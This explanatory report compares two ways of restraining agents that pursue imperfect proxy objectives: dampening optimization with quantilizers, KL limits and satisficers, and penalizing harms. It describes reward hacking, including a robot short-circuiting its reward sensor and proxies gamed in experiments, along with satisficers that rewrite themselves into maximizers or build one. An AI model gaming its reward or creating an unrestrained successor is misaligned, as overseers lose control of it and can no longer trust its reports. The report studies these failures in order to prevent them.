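# Dampening goal pursuit versus penalizing harms as routes to safe agents

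## Two ways to restrain an agent with an imperfect goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Designers usually supply the goal as a score, such as points in a game, ratings from human judges, or the number of software tests that pass. The score rarely captures everything they want, and an agent that maximizes it can do damage. Designers can weaken the agent's pursuit of the score, or leave the pursuit at full strength and penalize the agent for the harm it does. Both approaches give up some score for some safety, but they depend on different knowledge and fail in different ways.

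In this report, the true objective is what the designers want, which they cannot write down in full. The proxy objective is the score they give the agent, which only partly tracks the true objective.

### How a score comes apart from the goal behind it

Neth's decision theory paper *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a university department that uses its publication count to measure research success. At first, the count and the quality of the research rise together. Once only the count matters, staff spend their limited time publishing variations of the same paper instead of pursuing significance and originality, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

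Neth also gives a toy example with numbers. Suppose the true objective is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the proxy is x alone because beauty is hard to measure. Limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. A world that starts at x = 3, y = 3 has a true value of 6, and the best reachable world (about 3.32 of each) has a true value of 6.64. An agent that maximizes x puts all available resources into x and ends at roughly x = 4.25, y = 0. This raises the proxy by 1.25 but lowers the true value by 1.75. If the world starts at x = 2, y = 2, the same end point is a slight improvement, from 4 to 4.25, so maximizing a proxy is not always worse than doing nothing. But Neth reproduces a general theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that if every feature of the world takes resources, maximizing the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to the lowest possible value. How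 bad that is depends on how much those features mattered and how far they could fall.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes an AI system for identifying defects in which an automated judge graded the explanations. Revised instructions raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

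The general pattern goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, all of which could afflict the department:

- Regressional: picking the highest score also picks for error in the score, so the department with the longest publication list is partly good and partly lucky.
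- Causal: acting on the score fails to move the goal, because the link between them ran through something else. Able researchers may publish more, but an order to publish more makes nobody able.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in unusual conditions where the old relation no longer holds. Nobody writes two hundred careful papers a year.
- Adversarial: people or systems with aims of their own exploit the score, as when colleagues trade authorships.

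*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests that these forms tend to appear in roughly that order as optimization gets stronger. This is a problem for testing because a proxy can look fine under weak optimization and then break with little warning under strong optimization.

If the score is the goal plus an error, a very high score is likely to contain a high error as well as a high goal value, so the gap between score and goal grows at extreme scores. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances of 3 and 1. On average, three quarters of any score then comes from the goal. A score of 4 contains 3 of goal and 1 of error, and a score of 8 contains 6 and 2. The gap has doubled, but so has the goal value, so raising the score further still improves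 the outcome. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the goal value keeps rising even though its correlation with the score fades towards zero among the top-scoring options.

The error may instead be heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If the goal has no such tail, the highest scores come almost entirely from error. In one construction by Majka and El-Mhamdi, where large errors also go with low true value, pushing the score to its limit drives the goal to its minimum. For cases where error and goal are independent, the essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* recommends optimizing fully if the error is light-tailed and holding back if it is heavy-tailed. Designers seldom know which kind of error they have, so the case for restraint depends partly on how often real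 proxies have heavy-tailed errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi list this empirical question as future work.

### Measuring how hard an agent pushes

Dampening an agent's goal pursuit requires some notion of how strongly it pursues that goal. Optimization pressure is how strongly the agent favours actions with a high proxy score, relative to an ordinary way of acting called the base policy. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. The base policy might be the behaviour of a human doing the same job, or of a language model before further training.

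The usual yardstick for the departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each action, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the base policy, and the natural logarithm gives the divergence in units called nats. Suppose a human courier takes two routes equally often, and the agent takes the faster one nine times in ten. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The divergence is zero if the agent copies the courier exactly, and infinite if the agent sometimes takes a route the courier never takes.

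OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place. If an agent draws actions from the base policy until one falls in a chosen set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. Accepting only the top tenth of actions gives a divergence of 2.3 nats, and accepting only the top hundredth gives 4.6. Drawing several samples and keeping the best optimizes less strongly, with a divergence of at most 0.64 nats for the best of four and at most 3.2 for the best of 64.

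However, distance from the base policy doesn't measure danger. Wahi points out that a large departure can go in a direction where the score stays accurate, while a small one can make a nearby exploit much more likely. For example, if the base policy uses an exploit 1% of the time and the agent uses it 10% of the time, with all other behaviour scaled down evenly, the divergence is only about 0.14 nats, less than half that of the courier's harmless preference for the faster route.

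### The two routes as formulas

Dampening means lowering optimization pressure without naming which outcomes are harmful. Penalizing harms means subtracting a cost for specified or measured harm from the score, while still maximizing the result. Let U(a) be the proxy score of action a, C(a) its measured harm, and λ (lambda) the price per unit of harm. An agent with a harm penalty solves this problem:

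maximize U(a) − λ · C(a)

A dampened agent solves a different one:

maximize the average of U(a) under π, subject to D(π, π₀) ≤ δ

D measures departure from the base policy, for example by KL divergence, and δ (delta) is the maximum departure allowed. The dampened agent chooses a probability for each action, because its departure from ordinary behaviour depends on how often it takes each one.

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a room full of vases and earns points for speed. If it loses ten points per broken vase, it searches for the fastest path that spares the vases. If that path runs over the cat, the robot loses no points for it. A dampened robot is only somewhat faster than the human porters whose behaviour serves as its base policy. It mostly avoids the cat, the lamp and the vases because the porters mostly do, so nobody has to list them. But the porters sometimes drop things,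 so the robot will too, and within its allowance it may do so more often.

A penalty requires a description of harm with no loopholes that an agent searching at full strength could find. The penalty is also a measure that the agent optimizes against, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. For example, if the penalty depends on how many upright vases a camera detects, a robot can avoid it by propping up a broken vase.

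A dampener requires less than a catalogue of harms, but it still needs a tolerably safe source of behaviour and a sensible allowance. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such "trusted" distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their errors. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate for familiar tasks, but there is no record of it for tasks that no human has performed.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy. Better oversight lets developers detect bad behaviour and penalize it. Limits on optimization are meant to work even where bad behaviour goes undetected in training, on the intuition that an agent needs more optimization pressure to discover an exploit than to discover the intended behaviour. That intuition is plausible for elaborate exploits but less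 so where cheating is easier than the task. Agents that simply optimize less strongly also plan and act less well in general, and Shah and colleagues do not expect the safety gained to be worth the performance lost.

Neither approach can make up for a thoroughly bad reward. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), an unreliable reward stays unreliable under weaker optimization pressure, and reshaping the reward does not protect it from excessive pressure. The survey recommends combining limits on drift with changes to the reward.

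### Why the shape of the formula does not settle the class

A formula's form doesn't always show whether it penalizes a harm or dampens goal pursuit. The most widely used dampener is written as a penalty. When training language models, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which penalizes the model for moving away from where it started, whether or not the change is harmful. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the KL penalty keeps the model in the region where the proxy is accurate but also limits how much the model can learn, which are the benefit and the drawback of dampening.

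A theorem in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) shows what limiting an agent's distance from a reference policy can guarantee on its own. It assumes that the true reward correlates with the proxy to a known degree r. The agent's true improvement over the reference policy is then at least r times its proxy reward, minus a term that grows with its distance from that policy. This term is multiplied by √(1 − r²), so it vanishes when the correlation is perfect, and the agent can optimize freely. The weaker the correlation, the more each step away from ordinary behaviour lowers the guaranteed improvement. Designers do not need to list harms to use the bound, but they do need to know r.

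A penalty for broken vases sits in the same place in the formula as the distance penalty but works differently. A robot that takes a strange but safe path incurs the distance penalty and no vase penalty. If a robot breaks vases exactly as often as the porters do, it incurs the full vase penalty but no distance penalty.

Some designs are hard to classify even by this test. Impact penalties discourage an agent from changing the world but don't target a specific harm, and *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* lists a general limit on an agent's influence as one of their possible roles.

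### Constraints and gates

A hard constraint forbids harm above some level instead of pricing it: maximize U subject to C ≤ d. It still requires a description of harm, but in principle no amount of score can buy a violation. In practice, training often enforces the constraint through a price after all. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives the standard form, in which the agent maximizes

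J_R − λ · (J_C − d)

where J_R is expected reward, J_C is expected cost and d is the limit. Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a price on breaking the constraint that training adjusts until the constraint holds. Suppose the limit is one broken vase per hundred trips, the price starts at zero, and each round of training raises it by half the excess. The robot breaks five vases, so the price rises to 2. At that price it breaks three, and the price rises to 3. Now it breaks one, the excess is zero, and the price stays put. A limit on distance from the base policy can have a multiplier too, which is why dampening turns up sometimes as a limit and sometimes as a subtraction.

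Penalties and constraints can produce the same agent. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in control problems, some finite penalty for failure is always enough to make the best policy for the penalized task respect the safety constraint. Designers often cannot compute the smallest penalty that works, but in theory they can set a larger one without losing optimality. The result covers only the failures that the designers have specified, so the penalty may not prevent harms they left out.

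Gating combines the two routes more thoroughly. A gate multiplies the task reward by a safety factor between 0 and 1, so the task counts for less when risk is high. In *SCPO* (2023), a method for safe reinforcement learning (training by reward under safety limits), a factor of 0 marks an action that always violates the constraint, and a factor of 1 leaves the reward unchanged. If a shortcut is worth 100 points but is certain to break a vase, and a safe route is worth 4, a penalty of 50 still leaves the shortcut ahead, 50 to 4. A factor of 0 reduces the shortcut's reward to 0, whatever its size. But if the agent underestimates the danger and sets the factor at 0.2, the shortcut is worth 20 and still beats the safe route.

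A gate requires an estimate of harm, as a penalty does, and responds by weakening the pursuit of the task, as a dampener does. Because it does this only near recognized danger, it should reduce task performance less than dampening everywhere, but it leaves the agent exposed to dangers that the estimate misses. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to driving, using a learned model of danger to set how far the task reward is suppressed.

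Seven designs illustrate these distinctions. Quantilizers choose at random among the better ordinary actions, and satisficers stop once a result is good enough. Impact penalties lower an agent's score for changing its environment. Developers also keep language models near their starting point during fine-tuning, build gates into driving agents, train chat models to refuse some requests or answer them in part, and try to limit the side effects of agents that use software tools. Each design can be judged by what its builders must know beforehand, how it fails when they are wrong, and how much capability it gives up.

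## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

A quantilizer uses a proxy score to rank the actions its base policy might take, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With q = 0.1, it takes a random action from the best tenth of ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the design in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer built on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Such a quantilizer should get better results than the human usually does, using methods the human might have used.

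The fraction q is a share of probability, so common actions take up more of it than rare ones. Suppose a human courier chooses among five routes, and the agent's proxy objective is speed:

| Route | Human courier | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (slowest) | 50% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0% |
| C | 14% | 40% |
| D | 5% | 50% |
| E (fastest) | 1% | 10% |

The top tenth of the courier's behaviour consists of all the trips on E (1%), all the trips on D (5%), and 4 of the 14 percentage points on C. Dividing each share by 0.1 gives the quantilizer's probabilities. In general, every action above the cut-off becomes 1/q times as likely as before, every action below it gets probability zero, and an action on the cut-off gets the remaining probability.

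Now suppose route E crosses a railway at a broken barrier, and nobody has told the agent. The courier takes that risk on 1 trip in 100, the quantilizer on 1 trip in 10, and a maximizer on every trip. The quantilizer would copy the courier if q were 1, and would take route E every time, like the maximizer, if q were 0.01.

### Why expected cost stays within a fixed multiple

Taylor's main result limits the harm a quantilizer can do without describing any harm. Write π₀(a) for the base policy's probability of action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's, and c(a) for the action's cost, which can be any quantity that is never negative. The proof goes as follows:

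1. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q. Actions above the cut-off reach this limit exactly, actions below it have Q(a) = 0, and an action on the cut-off gets at most its full share.
2. Multiplying both sides by the cost gives Q(a)·c(a) ≤ π₀(a)·c(a)/q. The inequality survives because c(a) is never negative.
3. Adding this up over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's.

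If the base policy chooses an action 1 time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at most 1 time in 1,000. If that action does £1 million of damage and all others are harmless, the expected damage per decision is £100 under the base policy and at most £1,000 under the quantilizer. With q = 0.01, it could reach £10,000.

The proof holds whatever c measures, so the same limit covers the vase, the lamp and the cat. MIRI gives the example of a system for curing cancer that might reduce cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common. If the base policy almost never does this, the quantilizer will rarely do it either, however well the action scores. The same applies to handing the whole job to a maximizer, which would score very well but is something humans rarely do.

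The limit is relative, though, so if the courier crosses at the broken barrier on 1 trip in 20, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 can cross there on every trip without violating it. The limit does cap the probability of each separate action, unlike a KL budget, which only constrains an average.

### A penalty on every possible harm

Taylor's conservative cost constraint requires an agent's expected cost to be at most 1/q times the base policy's for every non-negative cost function. Taylor also proved a converse result, that a quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of all policies that satisfy this constraint.

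To see why, suppose some policy π makes one action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy π₀ does. Under a cost function that assigns 1 to that action and 0 to every other, a policy's expected cost equals its probability of taking the action. The expected cost of π is then more than 1/q times that of π₀, which violates the constraint. Any policy that satisfies the constraint must therefore have π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q for every action a.

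The quantilizer achieves the highest average score possible under these ceilings. It gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as its ceiling allows, then does the same for the next, until all the probability is assigned. Any other policy under the same ceilings gives probability to some action while a higher-ranked one is still below its ceiling. Moving probability to the higher-ranked action raises the average score, or leaves it unchanged if the two actions tie.

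The result links the two routes to safe agents. Suppose the proxy overstates the true value of each action by some hidden cost, and designers know only that this cost averages at most k under the base policy. They want the policy with the best guaranteed true value, whichever hidden cost function turns out to be the real one:

maximize, over π, the minimum over c of the average of U(a) − c(a) under π

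In the worst case, all the hidden cost falls on the action whose probability π has raised by the largest factor. That action can carry a cost of k/π₀(a) without pushing the base policy's average above k. The problem then becomes:

maximize the average of U(a) under π, minus k × the largest value of π(a)/π₀(a)

A quantilizer solves this problem. The formula resembles a score with a harm penalty, but it penalizes making any action more common, because any action might be the harmful one. A quantilizer therefore acts as if it were penalized for all possible harms at once, each as severe as it could be given what the designers know about the base policy.

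The formula also shows how to choose q. Suppose proxy scores under the base policy are spread evenly from 0 to 20, and the hidden cost averages 0.5. A quantilizer's average score is 20 − 10q, so its guaranteed true value is 20 − 10q − 0.5/q. Copying the base policy guarantees 9.5, while choosing from either the top half or the top tenth guarantees 14. The best choice is q ≈ 0.22, which guarantees about 15.5. At q = 0.01 the average score is 19.9, but the hidden cost could average 50, so the guarantee falls to −30.1. If the hidden cost under the base policy averages 10 or more, no q below 1 improves on copying.

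To choose q well, the designers need some idea of how much hidden harm ordinary behaviour does. If they set q too high, the agent is mediocre, and if they set it too low, the agent may take mostly harmful actions.

The random choice is essential. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that many algorithms combine imitation and optimization by maximizing a weighted sum of the two. Such an agent can settle on a single action. If the base policy spreads its choices evenly over 10,000 actions, always taking one of them makes that action 10,000 times as likely, and its possible hidden harm grows by the same factor. With a continuous range of actions, the possible harm has no limit.

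### When the proxy leaves out benefits as well as harms

Taylor's proof assumes that the proxy leaves out only costs, but a proxy may also leave out benefits. A courier who takes the slow road might check on an elderly customer, which nobody thought to include in the score. A quantilizer that abandons the slow road loses that benefit, and the limit on expected cost does not include this loss.

Carey handles this by writing the true objective as the proxy U plus a hidden part I, which can be positive or negative. The agent also has demonstrations of the task, which serve as its base policy. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the average of I over them is at least −k. In other words, a teacher may leave things out of the score, but must then show them in the demonstrations. The best strategy depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be for any single action:

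| What limits the hidden part | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits are at most c; harms have no limit | Quantilizing, with a suitable q | Quantilizer's average U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Harms are at most c; benefits have no limit | Full optimization or imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest U − c, or base policy's average U − k |
| Neither has a limit | Imitation | Base policy's average U − k |

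The first row, with c = 0, is Taylor's original case. Even modest hidden benefits weaken the guarantee considerably. With k = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the hidden part can lower the quantilizer's true value by at most 5 if there are no hidden benefits, but by as much as 14 if an action can have a hidden benefit of 1. The bound is looser because benefits might offset some of the harm in the demonstrations' average, and the quantilizer may keep the harm while dropping the benefits.

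In the second row, a quantilizer can suffer as much hidden harm as the maximizer for a lower score, because every action above its cut-off might carry the full harm c while all the hidden benefits belong to actions below it. Suppose the best proxy score is 20, the base policy averages 10, and k is 0.5. If no action can do more than 5 points of hidden harm, full optimization guarantees 15 and imitation guarantees 9.5, so the designers should let the agent optimize. If hidden harm can reach 50, they should have it imitate the base policy.

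In the third row, any departure from the demonstrations is unsafe. It must make at least one action more common and another less common. The first action may carry an enormous hidden harm and the second an enormous hidden benefit, balanced so that the demonstrations still look adequate. The loss from departing can then be arbitrarily large.

The usefulness of quantilizing therefore depends on which row describes the job. An agent with wide freedom of action belongs in the third row, because it could do very great good or harm that no score captures. The first row suits narrow jobs, possibly including a parcel robot's, in which ordinary behaviour sometimes goes badly wrong but seldom does much good that the score misses.

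Taylor's theorem requires a limit on hidden benefits, but not on each action's hidden harm. A single action can be arbitrarily harmful, provided the base policy takes it rarely enough to keep the average harm at k. A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum essay about building quantilizers from language models, wrongly says that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden harm has an upper limit.

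### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit:

- In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley between two hills and should reach a finishing line quickly. The proxy rewarded the car for being far to the right. There were 901 human demonstrations.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward without falling. The proxy was the average forward lean of its ankle, which went with good performance among the human players. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
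- In Video Pinball, an Atari game, the proxy was the game's own score. The true objective subtracted a charge for time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, where a player can keep it bouncing indefinitely by nudging the table. There were 380 demonstrations.

Carey trained each quantilizer to copy the top fraction q of demonstrations, ranked by the proxy, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. An imitator learned from all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the proxy without restraint.

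The maximizers gamed the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true objective in every task. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01, and larger values of q gave no substantial improvement there. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

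This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the theory. Only Video Pinball met the condition for the guarantee, since the bumper charge could lower the true objective but never raise it. Carey notes two gaps between the theorem and the experiments. The agents saw samples of human play, not the full base policy, and they learned only an approximation of the best fraction. The samples could also be very small. The top hundredth of 3,835 demonstrations is about 38 games, but the top hundredth of 380 is about four, which gives an agent little to learn from. An agent that copies badly may also do things no demonstrator did, in which case the ceiling on each action's probability no longer holds.

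The experiments date from 2019 and used small networks with five training runs per quantilizer, so they are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that beating a maximizer is a low bar when the proxy is easy to exploit, because imitation does it too.

### Rewards that are wrong in a few places

Ordinary behaviour can come from sources other than human demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that explores its surroundings and chooses at random among the states with a high observed reward. In a few corrupt states, the observed reward is wrong. One of the paper's examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

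Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and at most a fraction ε of states are corrupt. The agent visits every state, keeps those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one uniformly at random, and stays there. If good states are plentiful, at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass this test. The chance of picking a corrupt one is at most ε/(1 − δ), so the average true reward is at least δ × (1 − ε/(1 − δ)). The best threshold is δ = 1 − √ε, which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √ε)² per step. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent sets its threshold at about 0.97 and loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can lose almost all of the true reward.

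The bound depends on what the agent samples. Many routes may lead into the shower, so an agent choosing at random among high-scoring policies could just be choosing among different ways to get there. Everitt and colleagues therefore have their more general agent select policies that collect reward in different places. They regard this agent as a theoretical device, because it would need far too much data, memory and computation. Adding noise to an ordinary agent's choices fails for a similar reason, since if most actions lead to the corrupt state, random actions will usually lead there too.

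They tested the simpler agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The comparison agents were Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error, and a softmax version, which chooses more randomly but still favours high-valued actions. These are the average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps:

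| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile almost every time. The quantilizers usually did much better, but their results varied widely from run to run because an agent that picks the wrong tile stays there. The formula recommends δ = 0.8 for this grid. That setting gave the best result with four goal tiles but a very poor one with a single goal tile, where good states were not plentiful. Even then, choosing between the goal tile and the corrupt one with equal probability should have averaged 0.45, and the paper doesn't explain why the result was lower.

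Everitt and colleagues consider a real case, a boat-racing game in which an agent circled and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning. They estimate that by giving up about 20% of the observed score, a quantilizer could choose from a large range of winning strategies.

### Repeated decisions

The limit on expected harm described so far applies to a single choice. If the agent quantilizes each of many choices separately, the limit multiplies with every choice.

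Taylor illustrates this with two identical games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base policy picks numbers uniformly at random. With q = 0.125, an agent that treats the two games as one decision chooses uniformly among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, because those pairs make up the top eighth. An agent that quantilizes each game separately picks both numbers between 0.875 and 1.

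Suppose some harm occurs only when both numbers are in that top range. The base policy causes it 1 time in 64. The agent that treats the games as one decision causes it 1 time in 8, which is 8 times as often as the base policy and within the limit. The agent that plays them separately causes it every time, 64 times as often as the base policy, but earns 1.875 on average, compared with about 1.67 for the other agent.

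The limit soon becomes too loose to be useful as sequences get longer. If an agent makes 100 decisions and quantilizes each at q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely. To keep the limit for the whole sequence at 10, the agent would have to use q ≈ 0.977 for each decision, so it would rule out only the worst 2.3% of actions each time. An answer to the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* similarly points out that an agent chaining together 100 actions at the 99th percentile of human behaviour soon ends up somewhere that human behaviour does not lead. The guarantee no longer holds there, although the answer allows that this may not be all bad, since ordinary behaviour has not cured cancer either.

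The original limit holds for separate decisions if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each one. An agent that breaks vases at most ten times as often as the porters on each trip also breaks at most ten times as many in a year. But harm can also depend on the combination of actions. In another of Taylor's examples, an AI system buys or sells one Google share every minute, and the base policy decides which by a coin toss. Elsewhere, a computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. The trading system could time its trades to spell out the code of a hostile AI. Each trade would be only twice as likely as under the base policy, so adding up the harm trade by trade would show at most a doubling. Yet the coin tosses would produce that exact record with a probability of only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Taylor does not expect a system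 that quantilizes each trade separately to do this, but a rule that applies only to separate decisions would permit it.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, extended quantilization to sequences in which each action affects what the agent can do next. The setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The unknown cost is now a penalty attached to states, and it adds up over time, with later moments counting for less. Kosoy calls the resulting policy "quantilal". It solves this problem:

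maximize average reward − η × the largest ratio of time spent in a state under π to time spent there under the base policy

Here η (eta) sets how heavily a departure is penalized. If the porters spend 1% of their time beside the sleeping cat and the largest ratio is 5, the robot spends at most 5% of its time there. This limit applies to where the robot ends up, so a long run of individually ordinary steps cannot take it to a place the porters never go.

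A quantilal policy is no longer a random choice from a top fraction, because the agent cannot distribute its time among states however it likes. It is still easy to compute in principle. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* reduces the problem to a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model. However, the method requires a complete model of the environment, and the penalty must depend on single states. To cover the share-trading example, each state would have to include the whole record of past trades, so the number of states would be astronomical.

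### Where the base policy comes from

All of these guarantees compare the agent with its base policy, so they mean little if ordinary actions already have enormous unforeseen consequences, as even small human actions can. Suppose half of all ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. The base policy's average effect is zero, but its expected harm, counted without the benefits, is 500. At q = 0.1, the limit on the quantilizer's expected harm is 5,000, five times the most any action can do. In the worst case, every action in the top tenth is harmful, and the average effect falls from zero to −1,000. If the proxy score is unrelated to these distant consequences, the quantilizer will draw from both kinds of action and the effects will still balance, but the guarantee cannot assume this. The danger comes from an agent skilled enough to predict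 such consequences, with a proxy that favours the wrong ones.

A quantilizer also needs a base policy it can sample from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human text and asking it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. This is easy to do, but the model might imitate someone who wrongly believes they are good. The risk grows if the prompt specifies someone exceptionally capable. In rare samples, the model might even imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable human, and selecting for the highest scores could favour those samples.

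Better prediction does not solve the problem either. A highly accurate model of one courier may predict route C with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A model of many couriers offers more variety but includes the habits of careless ones. A base policy that gives every possible action equal probability offers the most variety and the least protection, because it does not favor human or cautious actions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers of that kind in its analysis.

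The essay concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying language model, because the agent becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful. A reader replies that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than agents built in other ways, and that the worst risks come from base policies that were already unsafe. Both points follow from the factor 1/q. If ordinary behaviour succeeds at a task 1 time in 1,000, a quantilizer needs q of about 0.001 to succeed reliably. Its expected harm may then be 1,000 times the base policy's, which may be acceptable if the base policy is extremely safe. No value of q will help if ordinary behaviour never succeeds at the task.

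In practice, developers often use a close relative of the quantilizer called best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, so best-of-N makes it at most N times as likely as it was under the language model alone. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but its choice ranks slightly lower on average, at the 91st percentile of the base policy's answers rather than the 95th. A larger N raises the limit and takes more computing time.

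*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) warns that best-of-N is vulnerable to reward hacking if the reward model is accurate only on typical answers, the situation quantilizers are meant for. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each answer's score before choosing the best. This combines a penalty with a dampener, and it works only if measured uncertainty is low for typical answers and high for the unusual ones that exploit the reward model.

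## Satisficers and agents with bounded aspirations

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected score reaches a threshold, even if better actions exist. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word in 1956 to describe how people and animals settle for what is good enough. Unlike a quantilizer, a satisficer does not need a base policy or a random draw.

Suppose a robot should deliver at least 20 parcels by evening, and its three plans have expected deliveries of 18, 22 and 60. The 60-parcel plan involves seizing every van in the city. A satisficer rejects the first plan but accepts either of the others, and its definition does not favour the modest plan over the extreme one. If any action reaches the threshold, the maximizing action does too, so a satisficer may choose it. A quantilizer that samples from porters' usual actions would rarely seize the vans, because porters rarely do.

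A satisficer also differs from an agent that maximizes a capped score. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes an agent meant to make nine paperclips on average. The satisficer stops once it is 90% sure of having made ten. An agent that maximizes a score capped at nine keeps going, because counting the paperclips again always makes it slightly more certain that they exist.

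### How a satisficer can end up maximizing

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to change its own code may turn itself into a maximizer:

1. A maximizer makes the best available choice every time, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. The expected score is therefore at least as high with a maximizer in charge, unless other agents punish maximizers.
2. If a satisficer can reach its threshold through some complicated plan, it can also reach it by becoming a maximizer and leaving the plan to its new self.
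3. Rewriting itself may be much simpler than working out the plan.

Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless their designers write very good rules to prevent this. But his argument shows only that becoming a maximizer is an acceptable action for a satisficer. Whether a satisficer takes that action depends on how it chooses among acceptable actions, for example whether it tries the simplest ones first.

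A reader's comment below the post gives a stronger example, in which the agent can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself. An agent with a threshold of nine paperclips enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers it nine, which it can refuse and take ten instead. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximizer would take the ten, so it expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Another reader replies that the satisficer need not rewrite itself if it chooses a whole strategy in advance, because it can plan to refuse the nine. It then behaves exactly like a maximizer in this game, but keeps its own way of choosing in games where several strategies reach the threshold.

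Forbidding an agent to change its own code does not solve the problem, because the agent could build a separate maximizer. With one modest action, the parcel robot might set up a scheduling program that maximizes deliveries. The program has no threshold, so it may keep taking over vans long after the twentieth parcel is delivered.

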